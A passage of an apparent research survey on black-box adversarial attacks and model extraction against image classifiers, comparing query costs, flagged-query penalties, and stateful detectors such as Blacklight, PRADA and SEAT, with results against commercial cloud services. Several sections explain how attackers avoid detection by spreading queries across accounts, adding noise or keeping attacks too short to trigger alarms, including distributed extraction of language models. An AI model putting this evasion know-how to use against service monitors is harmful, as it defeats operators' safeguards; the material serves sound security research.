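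The table makes direct attacks look better than they would against a real service, because it ignores the time each answer takes. In Square Attack, each picture depends on the answer to the last one. If an answer takes half a second, 2,317 queries take 19 minutes, however high the rate limit is. Such delays affect extraction less. In the method of Papernot and colleagues, the attacker knows all the pictures in a round before sending the first, and the last round alone has 3,200. NES falls in between, since the 50 queries in a gradient estimate don't depend on each other's answers. A direct attacker with many pictures can also work on several at once.

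Some victim models belong to services that don't sell predictions. Querying a social network's image filter is free, for example, but the attacker has to post a picture each time. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) cites a limit of 2,400 posts a day on X. At that rate, one account would need about a day for 2,317 queries and 4.6 years for 4 million. Such rate limits prevent the larger extractions far more effectively than prices do.

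Some systems impose no query limit. Eykholt and colleagues criticize researchers for routinely assuming free and unlimited queries, but the assumption held in some of the real cases they collect. Proofpoint, an email security company, attached its model's scores to the headers of the emails it scanned. Researchers sent it many emails, trained a copy of the model on the scores and used the copy to design emails that evaded the filter. In the break-even formula, E was large but almost free. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that defenders can slow an attack most while the attacker is gathering information, even if nothing stops it completely.

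### Local computing time

Query counts don't include the work the attacker does on their own computer. This work is negligible for Square Attack, but some attacks run 20 surrogate networks many times between queries.

Suya and colleagues argue that researchers should measure the computation used in transfer attacks by time. Papers on these attacks usually give every method the same number of gradient steps, for example ten for untargeted attacks, but a step takes longer with some methods than with others. Attackers care about the success rate they can achieve with the time and equipment they have, not the number of steps.

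To see whether this changes the rankings, they ran a set of targeted transfer attacks on DenseNet-201 for 30 minutes per batch of five pictures. Two of the attacks, SMI-FGSM and MIDI-FGSM, differ in how they smooth the gradient. SMI-FGSM, which averages it over neighbouring regions of the picture, was slightly better after 100 steps. But MIDI-FGSM completed almost twice as many steps in the same time, and was better when both attacks ran for 30 minutes. The gap between MIDI-FGSM and a third attack, Admix-FGSM, was also small when they were compared at equal steps and much larger at equal time.

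Running the attack longer does not always improve the results, and the attacker has no good way to tell when to stop. In these tests, the pictures fooled all the surrogates almost immediately, long before success on the victim model levelled off. The surrogates' loss is also an unreliable guide. Against an Inception-v3 trained on adversarial examples, transfer peaked after about ten steps, while the loss on the surrogates kept improving until the end. An attacker could test pictures from several stages on the victim model, but this would use queries to save computing time.

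Direct attacks also trade off queries against local computation. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to all the answers so far and uses it to choose the next query. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, Suya and colleagues compared a label-only attack of this kind with RayS, which needs hardly any local computation. Bayesian optimization succeeded more often for small numbers of queries, but RayS succeeded much more often for equal running times. The statistical model grows with every query, so the attack becomes slow and uses a great deal of memory, and the researchers stopped it at 1,000 queries. When the victim returned all its scores, Square Attack beat Bayesian optimization both for small numbers of queries and for equal running times.

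An attacker can also compare queries and computation by the time they take. The DenseNet-201 tests took 30 minutes for five pictures, or six minutes each. At ten queries a second, a direct attacker could send 3,600 queries in six minutes, more than the 2,317 that Square Attack needs on average for a targeted attack on ResNet-50. A full run of BASES with 20 surrogates takes 15 minutes for only 50 queries. On a fast and cheap service, an attack that needs few queries can therefore easily be slower. With a limit of 2,400 queries a day, 15 minutes of computation would be well worth the queries it saves.

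Computation matters most when queries are free, as when the victim model runs on the attacker's own machine inside a secure enclave. The attacker then spends only the time the victim model takes to answer and the time the attack takes to choose the next input. In their survey, Suya and colleagues therefore want researchers to report running time alongside query counts. They acknowledge that running times depend on the hardware and are hard to compare across papers, but still prefer them to step counts.

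### When some queries cost more than others

All the calculations so far treat queries as interchangeable. That suits a labelling service that charges the same for every picture. It doesn't suit a filter against pornography or malware, where an input that the filter classifies as bad can get the sender's account suspended. Debenedetti and colleagues call such an input a flagged query and propose counting it separately. With a as the price of any query and b as the additional price of a flagged one,

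$$\text{cost} = a\,Q_{\text{total}} + b\,Q_{\text{flagged}}$$

Whether a query is flagged depends only on the victim model's output. A picture of a puppy counts as flagged if the filter mistakes it for pornography. A successful adversarial example doesn't count, even though a person would immediately see that it is pornographic.

Debenedetti and colleagues evaluated existing attacks on this measure using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with each photograph's original class treated as the forbidden one. They measured the median number of queries needed to bring the median distance from the original down to 10 under the ℓ2 norm, or to 8/255 under ℓ∞. OPT, in the table below, is the predecessor of Sign-OPT and uses a binary search for every direction it tests.

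| Attack | Norm | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | ℓ2 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ2 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | ℓ∞ | 328 | 244 (74%) |

One would expect attacks that work along the decision boundary to have near 50% of their queries flagged. But this share is a poor guide to the number of flagged queries. RayS has one of the highest shares but by far the fewest flagged queries, because it needs so few queries overall.

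Debenedetti and colleagues then redesigned four of the attacks to make fewer flagged queries but more unflagged ones. Across their tests, flagged queries fell by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The table shows how many more unflagged queries this took on ImageNet. The compromise versions make somewhat more flagged queries to avoid a very large increase in unflagged ones.

| Attack | Flagged queries divided by | Unflagged queries multiplied by |
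|---|---|---|
| RayS | 2.37 | 3.42 |
| RayS, compromise | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| OPT | 7.25 | 352 |
| OPT, compromise | 4.09 | 4.62 |
| Sign-OPT | 1.81 | 387 |
| HopSkipJump (ℓ2) | 1.56 | 1,419 |

The compromise version of RayS makes fewer flagged and unflagged queries, so it is better whatever each kind costs. For the ℓ2 attacks, whether the change is worthwhile depends on the ratio of b to a. The two tables together show that the redesigned HopSkipJump makes about 340 fewer flagged queries but about 1.13 million more unflagged ones, so it is worthwhile only if a flagged query costs at least 3,300 times as much as an unflagged one.

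It is partly guesswork whether real penalties are that steep. Debenedetti and colleagues start from the published rules of two social networks. Meta restricts an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but lets users put 1,000 photos in one album. X suspends accounts after "repeated violations", which they take to mean five to ten, and allows 2,400 posts a day. They infer that an account can send 1,000 to 10,000 times as many unflagged queries as flagged ones. HopSkipJump needs a ratio of 3,300, which falls inside that range, but they are rightly cautious about whether the ℓ2 attacks would be practical.

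In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) object that this approach treats unflagged queries as nearly free. In their example, an attacker on X needs a new account after ten violations or after reaching the daily post limit. A hundred flagged queries use up 10 accounts, while the accompanying million unflagged queries use up about 400.

By this calculation, a flagged query uses up a tenth of an account and an unflagged one 1/2,400, a ratio of only 240. At that ratio, the redesigned HopSkipJump would use up more than five times as many accounts as the original. At a ratio of 10,000, it would use up about 24% fewer. The two papers differ mainly in how long an account lasts. If the attacker can wait until the next day and keep using the same account, each unflagged query uses up less of it and the ratio rises, so a patient attacker has more reason to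 avoid flagged queries than one in a hurry.

Salmani and colleagues give each unflagged query a weight of 1 and each flagged query a weight of c\*, which can be any number from 1 upwards, then adapt the attack to c\*. Ordinary attacks correspond to c\* = 1, and those of Debenedetti and colleagues to an infinite c\*. Salmani and colleagues report improvements of up to 40% over earlier attacks in some settings. At c\* = 1,000, the total weight of the queries they use to locate the boundary is about two fifths that of a binary search. Their attacks also did better than those of Debenedetti and colleagues when only flagged queries counted, so some of the extra million queries in the earlier work were apparently unnecessary even for reducing the number of flagged queries.

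Debenedetti and colleagues also tried RayS on a commercial detector of pornographic images, using 200 ImageNet photographs that another classifier had labelled as unsafe. To reach a median distance of 32/255, the original attack took 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while the redesigned one took 311, of which 79 were flagged. If each account lasts for seven violations, the original attack needs about 25 accounts and the redesigned one about 12. The detector did not penalize flagged queries, since its customers are supposed to send it unsafe images, so the experiment measured how many flags the attack would trigger but not how a platform would respond.

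Score-based attacks typically start from the original picture and stop at the first success, so every query before the last is flagged. The total number of flagged queries can still be low. Square Attack averaged 73 queries on ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, which would mean an average of 72 flagged queries. That is fewer than any label-only attack in the first table made, though those attacks had to meet tighter or different limits. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that a system guarding against bad content would return scores at all.

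### Flagged queries on the surrogate route

An attacker with a ready-made surrogate makes no flagged queries while crafting the picture, so Debenedetti and colleagues call such attacks perfectly stealthy. But the filter flags any submitted picture that fails to fool it. If each submission succeeds with probability p, the attacker triggers an average of 1/p − 1 flags per success. This is about one flag for every four successes at p = 0.787 and 28 flags per success at p = 0.034, which is still well below the 244 for RayS.

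Extraction triggers flags earlier. To learn where the filter draws its boundary, the surrogate has to see examples from both sides, so some of the training pictures must be ones that the victim model classifies as bad. If a share f of the E extraction queries is flagged, and a direct attack makes F flagged queries per success, the surrogate route starts to save flagged queries at

$$N = \frac{fE}{F - (1/p - 1)}$$

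successes. Suppose a filter could be copied with 6,400 queries, half of them flagged. Compared with RayS, extraction would break even at 14 successes if p = 0.787. If only a tenth were flagged, three would be enough. These are again illustrations, because Debenedetti and colleagues leave the number of flagged queries in extraction to later work. The attacker has some control over f through the choice of training pictures, but a surrogate that has seen very few bad ones may misplace the boundary and transfer less well.

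The timing of the flags matters too. A direct attacker might succeed on the first picture after 244 flags. In the example with half of the queries flagged, the extracting attacker would collect 3,200 flags before submitting any adversarial pictures, and a platform that suspends accounts after ten violations would have many chances to interrupt the extraction. A hybrid attacker with a ready-made surrogate avoids most of these early flags, because flags come only from the pictures that fail to transfer and from the queries the attacker then sends to correct them.

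## How visible each route is to the defender

Attacks through a surrogate have a reputation for leaving no trace. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The attacker crafts the adversarial example offline, on the surrogate.
2. The attacker sends the victim model only a few finished inputs.
3. Therefore, the owner of the victim model has nothing to detect.

In a surrogate-based attack, the attacker crafts the adversarial input offline but needs a surrogate model first. Downloading one takes no queries to the target, while extracting one from the target takes thousands or millions, all of which the target's owner can record. Hybrid attackers also query the target while they are still modifying the image.

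The number of finished inputs the attacker submits depends on the transfer rate, and at 3.4% it is about 29 per success. If any misclassified picture will do, those 29 can be unrelated. But if the attacker needs one particular picture to be misclassified, all 29 are versions of the same photograph, which is the pattern many detectors look for.

Even when both premises are true, the conclusion is slightly too strong, because the owner still receives the final input and can inspect it. Inspection helps little in practice. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) note in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that researchers have found individual adversarial examples hard to recognize. Their own detector looks for a suspicious series of queries, and they concede that by definition it can't catch an attack that makes no queries before the final submission.

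The argument therefore holds for an attacker who downloads a good surrogate and succeeds within one or two attempts. Other attackers send a series of queries, and how visible they are depends on the pattern of those queries.

### Comparing each query with earlier ones

*Stateful detection* compares each query with the history of earlier ones. The detector that Chen and colleagues built for image classifiers keeps a separate history for each account:

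1. The service converts each submitted picture into a list of 256 numbers, called its code, and stores the code.
2. For each new picture, the service finds the 50 closest codes in the account's history and averages their distances from the new one.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the service counts this as a detected attack.
4. The service clears the account's history and cancels the account, either immediately or after a random number of further queries.

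With E(x) for the code of picture x and N(x) for its 50 nearest earlier pictures, the service detects an attack when

$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_{x_j \in N(x)} \|E(x) - E(x_j)\|_2 < \delta$$

The codes come from a small neural network trained on pairs of pictures. Training pulls the two codes together if the pair shows the same picture before and after a change such as a rotation, and pushes them at least a fixed distance apart if the pictures are different. The service compares codes rather than raw pixels because a slight rotation changes most pixels a great deal while leaving the picture looking the same. Chen and colleagues set the threshold δ so that 0.1% of ordinary training pictures would cause a false alarm if someone submitted them all in random order.

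Direct attacks are easy to detect this way because their queries cluster around one picture. With its default settings, the label-only version of NES queries noisy copies of a picture at an ℓ2 distance of about 0.032 from it. If the detector compared raw pixels, its threshold would be about 5.07, or 158 times that distance.

The researchers tested their detector on a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned only labels, with perturbations limited to ε = 0.05 under ℓ∞. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

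| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Detections | Detections per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, targeted | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 19.6 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | 100% | 14,700 | 288 | 19.6 |
| Hybrid surrogate attack, untargeted | 14% | 8,192 | 82 | 10.0 |

The first two rates are equal because NES and Boundary Attack both reached the detector's maximum rate. The detector needs 50 earlier queries before it can detect anything, and it clears the history after each detection, so it can detect an attack at most once every 51 queries, or 19.6 times per thousand. The detection counts for both attacks are therefore their query counts divided by 51.

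The hybrid attack triggered about half as many detections per query as Boundary Attack, but it succeeded only 14% of the time, and each run used the same 8,192 queries. If failed runs triggered as many detections as successful ones, the hybrid attack would trigger about 586 detections per success, twice as many as Boundary Attack. This comparison favours the hybrid attack because its goal was easier, and the targeted version of it never succeeded.

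This test is weak evidence about surrogates in general, because the attacker trained a new surrogate for each picture, using the victim model's labels for altered versions of that picture. An attacker normally uses one extracted surrogate for many pictures and doesn't have to train it on altered versions of each.

The attacker loses an account with each detection, so Boundary Attack would need about 288 accounts for a single adversarial example. The most successful attack that Chen and colleagues designed against their detector still triggered 97 detections per success. They calculate that if the service kept each query for 100 hours, an attacker who wanted to avoid detection altogether would need more than a year for one picture. Storage costs little. A customer who sent 1,800 pictures a minute for 100 hours would produce 10.8 million codes, which take up 5.5 gigabytes and would have cost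 about $0.14 a month to store at the time.

### Matching fingerprints across accounts

An attacker with many accounts can continue each time the service cancels one. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares each query with those from all accounts and keeps the query history after a detection. To make this fast enough, it uses *hashes*, short strings calculated from the data by a method that is hard to reverse. Equal data gives equal hashes, so the service can look up matches in a table instead of measuring distances between queries.

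Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, describe the procedure with its usual settings:

1. The service rounds each brightness value to one of a few levels, 50 brightness steps apart.
2. It slides a window along the rounded values, 20 at a time for small pictures or 50 at a time for ImageNet photographs, and computes a hash for each position.
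3. It keeps 50 of these hashes as the picture's fingerprint.
4. If the fingerprint shares enough hashes with any stored one, the service treats the query as part of an attack and can refuse to answer it.

Rounding hides most small changes. A change that pushes a value to another level affects only the windows that contain that value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and 3,053 overlapping windows of 20 values, so one such change alters at most 20 hashes.

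Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on five direct attacks. It detected most of the attacks after two to six queries. Boundary Attack took just under 40 queries on average to detect, because it starts from an image of the target class instead of the original image. For the other attacks, Blacklight recognized more than 90% of all queries, while the 2019 detector recognized less than 2%.

This gap mostly reflects the rule about clearing the history. Under that rule, a detector can flag at most one query in 51, or 1.96%, however suspicious the rest are. But the rule matters if the attacker has many accounts. No attack succeeded when Blacklight rejected every query it flagged, whereas persistent attackers succeeded 78% to 100% of the time against the 2019 detector.

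Li and colleagues leave surrogate attacks to other defences, arguing that these succeed less often than direct attacks. That was reasonable in 2020, but targeted transfer attacks have improved a lot since.

### What extraction looks like

Extraction queries are spread over many pictures. In the method of Papernot and colleagues, 100 seed pictures grow into 800 after three rounds, which makes eight versions of each seed. After 6,400 queries there are still only 64 versions of each, whereas a targeted Square Attack sends an average of 2,317 versions of one photograph. A detector that averages over the 50 nearest neighbours is poorly suited to the early rounds of extraction, when an account may have sent far fewer than 50 versions of any picture.

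The queries still have a pattern. Each round moves all 784 pixels of a digit up or down by 0.1, which puts the new picture at an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from its parent, unless the attacker has to clip some values. The same distance therefore turns up again and again. *PRADA* (2018) describes a detector built on this observation:

1. For each new query, the service measures the distance to the nearest stored query from the same client that received the same label.
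2. It adds this distance to a list.
3. Once the list has more than 100 entries, the service removes extreme values and checks how closely the rest follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
4. If the fit is poor, the service raises an alarm.

The check in step 3 is the Shapiro–Wilk test, which calculates

$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i d_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (d_i - \bar{d})^2}$$

where d₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, d̄ is the average, and the constants aᵢ come from the normal distribution. W is close to 1 for a bell curve and lower when the distances pile up at a few values. Distances between ordinary pictures usually come close to a bell curve.

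On MNIST, PRADA detected the method of Papernot and colleagues after 120 queries, only 20 of which were artificial. At that point, the surrogate agreed with the victim model on about 40% of test digits, compared with 95.1% after a full run of 102,400 queries. The owner could therefore have stopped the extraction before the attacker had a useful surrogate. On German traffic signs, PRADA detected the attack after 430 queries, again soon after the attacker switched from natural to artificial images.

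SEAT (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) detects extraction by using an encoder to look for similar queries, much like the 2019 detector for direct attacks. According to Hooda and colleagues, it can force an attacker to create up to 65 accounts to copy one model.

Newer extraction methods don't necessarily produce the same pattern. *ES Attack* (2020) reports a data-free extraction of an MNIST classifier in which PRADA detected none of 300,000 artificial pictures. The attacker built the pictures from normally distributed noise, and the paper suggests this made the distances between them too small for PRADA to detect.

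Data-free pictures can be conspicuous when compared with the victim model's training data. The detector in *FDINet* (2023) measures how far the features of a client's queries are from those of the training data. It detected two data-free methods, DFME and DaST, with 100% accuracy from about 50 queries. This doesn't contradict the PRADA result, because PRADA compares a client's queries with one another. But FDINet could also flag an honest customer whose pictures differ from the training data.

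### Extraction spread over many accounts

The PRADA paper acknowledges that its detector misses an attacker who divides the queries among enough clients. The most recent tests of this problem use language models, which an attacker extracts by training a copy on the victim model's written answers. Because the queries in these tests are text, the results may not carry over to images.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, pool queries into windows of 1,500 and compare each window as a whole with past traffic, using *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a measure of how much two sets of samples differ. The table compares their detector with versions of PRADA and SEAT that they adapted to text.

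| Detector | False alarms | Detection, all queries from the attack | Detection, 5% from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 100% | 59.0% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 100% | 31.7% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 77.8% | 18.9% |

All three detectors had much lower detection rates when ordinary queries made up most of the window. In the last column, SEAT's detection rate is just over twice its false alarm rate.

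In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) placed 50 simulated attack accounts among real users of a chat service. Each sent about as many queries as a typical user. Detectors that examined one account at a time caught essentially nothing. The simplest kind of extraction takes its prompts from a published dataset. A detector that looked for groups of accounts with similar shifts in topic caught this kind in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

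However, attack accounts made up 14% to 50% of all accounts in those tests. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught the attack reliably without too many false alarms. A large provider would usually face a share that low, since even thousands of attack accounts are a small fraction of millions.

Real campaigns can be easier to spot than simulated ones. Khilar cites a campaign that Anthropic reported in 2026, in which more than 3,500 accounts exchanged over 151 million messages with its models in three months. Anthropic linked the accounts because they all used the same fixed prompt.

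Coordinated accounts can belong to honest customers, so correctly detecting them doesn't prove extraction. Khilar simulated honest customers who used three or ten accounts to test a model on a standard set of mathematics questions. The detector raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for extraction.

### The price of catching more attacks

Every detector needs a threshold. A looser one catches more attack queries but also more ordinary queries that happen to be similar. Hooda and colleagues analyse this trade-off with a simplified detector that rounds each pixel value to the nearest level and raises an alarm if two pictures round to exactly the same result. Suppose the attacker adds random noise to each of d pixel values, with a standard deviation of β times the gap between levels. If every value starts exactly on a level, the chance that none of them moves to another is

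$$s = \left(2\Phi\left(\frac{1}{2\beta}\right) - 1\right)^d$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In this model, if f is the false alarm rate, the detection rate can't exceed

$$1 - (1 - s)(1 - f)$$

For a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values, s is 99.8% at β = 0.1 but about 7% at β = 0.15. Hooda and colleagues give a much looser bound because they use the chance that every value changes level, although one change is enough to avoid a match. The detector can tolerate more noise if its levels are further apart, but then ordinary pictures also match more often.

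The researchers found the same trade-off in two real detectors, Blacklight and PIHA, both based on image hashing. At every threshold they tried, catching more attack queries also meant more false alarms, and more spread-out queries were harder to catch. On ImageNet, both detectors did poorly once the standard deviation of the noise exceeded 0.01.

Spreading out the queries with more noise also makes the attacker's gradient estimate worse, and steps along the worse estimates raised the loss less. An attack that is harder to detect per query may therefore need more queries.

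PRADA's tests show that false alarms depend heavily on how customers query the model. With a strict threshold for traffic signs, PRADA raised no false alarms but missed one of the extraction methods. A looser threshold detected that method after 440 queries, but caused many false alarms when the simulated customer was a car photographing the same sign repeatedly as it approached.

A low false alarm rate can still mean that most alarms are false, because attacks are rare. Let r be the share of queries that belong to attacks, t the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of ordinary queries that cause false alarms. The chance that an alarm is genuine is

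$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{rt}{rt + (1-r)f}$$

Suppose a service receives a million queries a day, of which 1,000 belong to attacks. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest produces 900 genuine alarms and 999 false ones, so 47% of its alarms are genuine. With only 100 attack queries a day, it would produce 90 genuine alarms and about 1,000 false ones, and the share would fall to 8%.

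Cancelling accounts after one alarm would be harsh at these rates. If false alarms were independent, a customer who sent 1,000 unrelated pictures would have a 63% chance of triggering at least one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service might need a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. The service could also wait for several alarms, but that would let attackers send more queries before losing an account.

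### Using changes in scores

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, try to reduce false alarms with a second test. Their detector first uses random samples of rounded pixels to collect sequences of similar queries, with a threshold loose enough to include many harmless ones. It then examines the victim model's scores.

For each sequence of queries, the detector tracks the score of the class that the victim model gave to the first picture. It applies the Ljung–Box test, which checks whether values in a series are correlated with earlier ones. An attacker builds each query on previous answers, so the scores tend to drift. Lee and colleagues expect the scores of harmless but similar pictures, such as stills from a security camera, to vary without such a pattern. The owner can see the scores even if customers receive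 only labels, so the test also works against label-only attacks.

The table shows how many sequences the method and Blacklight each classified as attacks on ImageNet. The comparison used 100 sequences of each kind, with 50 queries in each.

| Sequences | Blacklight, usual settings | Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
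| Noisy copies of one picture | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 96 | 0 | 0 |

The results on CIFAR-10 were similar, although the tuned version of Blacklight caught 53 of the 100 attacks there. On both datasets, Blacklight avoided false alarms only by missing about half of the attacks, while the two-stage method made no mistakes.

This perfect result is probably partly due to the choice of harmless sequences. The background in a security camera's stills hardly changes, and random noise has no trend. Lee and colleagues didn't test a sequence such as a car's photographs of a stop sign as the car approaches it. The score for "stop sign" may well rise steadily in such a sequence, and the second test could wrongly flag this as an attack.

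All these figures come from attacks that mostly ignore the detector. In 2023, Feng, Hooda and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks raised success rates against several stateful defences from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. Lee and colleagues found a smaller effect when they tested the same kind of attack on Blacklight. It succeeded on 7 or 11 of 20 ImageNet photographs, depending on the underlying attack, and never on CIFAR-10. It also never succeeded against the first stage of their own detector within 50,000 queries.

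### Attacks too short to detect

Each detector needs a minimum number of queries before it can raise an alarm.

| Detector | What it looks for | Earliest alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' detector | 50 similar earlier queries from one account | 51st query |
| Blacklight | One similar earlier query from any account | 2nd query |
| Two-stage method | Similar queries whose scores are correlated | 15th similar query |
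| PRADA | One client's distances that don't fit a bell curve | Just after the 100th query |

Researchers designed the earlier detectors when direct attacks took thousands of queries. DPAttack, the label-only method that starts from a prepared noise pattern, took about 20 on commercial services. It uses no surrogate, but it still ends before the 2019 detector can respond. Blacklight could match up to 19 of those queries to earlier ones, but Li and colleagues' tests predate DPAttack, so it's unclear how many it would match.

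A surrogate makes a direct attack less visible mainly by reducing the number of queries it needs. A targeted Square Attack with 2,317 queries could trigger the 2019 detector up to 45 times. Hybrid-Square, which tries a transfer attack first, averages 117 queries and could trigger it at most twice. BASES, which uses 20 downloaded surrogates, needs two or three queries for a targeted attack, too few to trigger any detector in the table except Blacklight.

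A service could lower these minimums, but its detection would be less accurate. Chen and colleagues chose 50 neighbours because with fewer, they had to tighten the threshold sharply to keep false alarms at 0.1%, which would make it easier for attackers to avoid detection.

Extraction gives the owner more time to detect the attack. A detector that needs 100 queries is too slow to catch a 20-query attack, but it can interrupt a 6,400-query extraction early. If the owner misses the extraction, later attacks with the same surrogate may take only one or two queries per picture, which would make them as hard to detect as attacks with a downloaded surrogate.

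## Results against commercial services

When researchers attack ResNet-50 on their own computer, they know that it takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and sorts them into 1,000 published classes. The pixel values from the attack enter the network unchanged. Someone attacking a commercial service usually knows neither the model nor the full list of labels, and the service may shrink and compress each picture before classifying it.

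Some tests on a company's servers involve fewer of these unknowns. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues used Google's and Amazon's services to train the digit classifiers that they then copied. Ilyas and colleagues point out that Google Cloud Vision differs because Google trained it on large amounts of its own data and sells it ready to use.

### Uploading a file

*Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, 2025) argues that query attacks work less well on cloud services than published results suggest. In most experiments, the attack changes the network's numerical input directly, which gives it advantages that a real attacker wouldn't have.

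One advantage is that compression doesn't affect the attacker's changes. Customers often upload JPEG files, and JPEG discards fine detail, which can include part of an attacker's change.

Resizing also makes many of the attacker's changes ineffective. A customer's photograph is usually larger than the network's input, so the service shrinks it. A common method, bilinear interpolation, computes each new pixel from the four nearest old ones. If the service shrinks the width and height to a quarter each, every new pixel replaces 16 old ones but depends on only four, so changing the other 12 does nothing. The attacker also has 16 times as many values to search, which, by the q/d rule, cuts the cosine between a gradient estimate and the true gradient to a quarter.

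Some attack code submits invalid images. Bandits, for example, doesn't keep pixel values between 0 and 255. A local network can process values outside this range, but an image file can't contain them.

Wu and colleagues list Bandits, SimBA, Square Attack and the more recent SQBA among the attacks whose published tests contain such mistakes. They ran the first three on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ε = 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries each, both on local models and through a cloud service. Bandits and Square Attack succeeded less often through the service, but the paper shows their rates only in graphs. SimBA succeeded about 5% of the time in both settings and usually ran out of queries.

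The cloud service in these tests appears to have been DeepAPI, which Wu and colleagues built themselves to run VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. The experiment therefore shows the effect of uploading a file, but not of an unfamiliar model or unknown labels. An attacker could reduce the resizing problem by shrinking the photograph before the attack, if the service accepts small pictures.

Testing on a local model is faster and cheaper than testing on a cloud service. A local model can answer more than 100 queries a second, while a cloud service takes half a second to two seconds for each. Attacking 1,000 photographs on a cloud service with 1,000 queries each would cost about $1,000. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) tested only 50 photographs on Google Cloud Vision because of the charges.

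### What compression and inspection do to finished pictures

Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, measured how well finished adversarial examples survive JPEG compression. They ran four score-based attacks with ε = 0.1 on a local ResNet, trying to make it label photographs of cats as dogs. Their own attack, ECLIPSE, uses a surrogate to choose which pixels to test. SimBA-DCT is a version of SimBA that changes frequencies instead of single pixels.

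The table gives the shares of pictures whose "dog" score fell by less than 0.05 and by less than 0.3 after compression. The last column is for a detector that examines the frequencies in a single picture. It gives the chance that the detector ranks an altered picture as more suspicious than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Attack | Score fell by less than 0.05 | Score fell by less than 0.3 | Detector |
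|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.7% | 89.3% | 0.50 |
| Square Attack | 15.3% | 26.7% | 0.96 |
| SimBA | 2.0% | 4.0% | 0.63 |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.3% | 4.7% | 0.73 |

In their conclusion, Panebianco and colleagues describe the 89% as adversarial success after compression, which overstates the result. ECLIPSE stops once the "dog" score passes 0.5. A picture that then loses 0.29 could fall to 0.21, and "dog" might no longer be the top label.

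These survival rates also don't apply directly to an attacker who uploads JPEG files throughout the attack, because the service's outputs already reflect the compression and the attacker keeps only changes that survive it. The rates are more relevant to someone who develops a picture through one interface and then posts it on a site that compresses it again.

Single adversarial examples are generally hard to recognize, but the detector's result for Square Attack is an exception. However, Panebianco and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack, using examples of that attack, and a service wouldn't know which attack to expect. Their detector couldn't recognize ECLIPSE's pictures at all, but ECLIPSE needed a median of 8,125 queries, which would give a stateful detector many queries to compare.

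People also noticed many of the changes. In a survey of 127 people, more than half of the ratings for pictures from SimBA and Square Attack were "very much visible", even though the changes were limited to ε = 0.05. Many laboratory results for direct attacks use the same limit.

### Image-labelling services

Transfer attacks can work on Google Cloud Vision without any queries before the final submission. In *StyLess* (2023), an untargeted attack crafted on a single ResNet-50 changed the service's top label on 85.2% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, compared with 75.6% for the best earlier method tested. A targeted attack in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022), also crafted on a ResNet-50, succeeded on 342 of 500 photographs, compared with 232 for the baseline. Transfer evidently doesn't require the surrogate to share the service's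 labels or training data.

It is less clear which transfer attack is best. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) evaluated 23 of them against 11 defences, including Google Cloud Vision. They found that earlier comparisons often used unfair settings. Under fair settings, DI, an early attack that randomly resizes the image before each gradient step, beat all later attacks of its type. They also found that attacks with the same perturbation limit differed greatly in how visible their changes were, so their success rates aren't fully comparable.

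Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferability of White-box Perturbations*, tested DSA, a label-only hybrid attack, on the image-recognition services of AWS, Azure, Baidu and Tencent. To make each candidate image, the attacker adds noise to the photograph and runs a gradient attack on one of four downloaded surrogates, then submits the result to the service. The noise and the limit on the size of the change differ for each candidate. The attacker uses a surrogate more often if its earlier candidates worked, and looks for smaller changes after each success.

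The test used 20 ImageNet photographs with up to 1,000 queries each. The ℓ2 limit was 16.38, which corresponds to a typical change of about 8 brightness steps per pixel value, and the ℓ∞ limit was 16/255. The services return a main category and a narrower one. Shen and colleagues used the main category, which is harder to change, as the service's decision.

| Service | Success under ℓ2 | Average queries | Success under ℓ∞ | Average queries |
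|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 90% | 171 | 70% | 335 |
| Azure | 90% | 133 | 90% | 133 |
| Baidu | 90% | 139 | 85% | 168 |
| Tencent | 100% | 30 | 90% | 108 |

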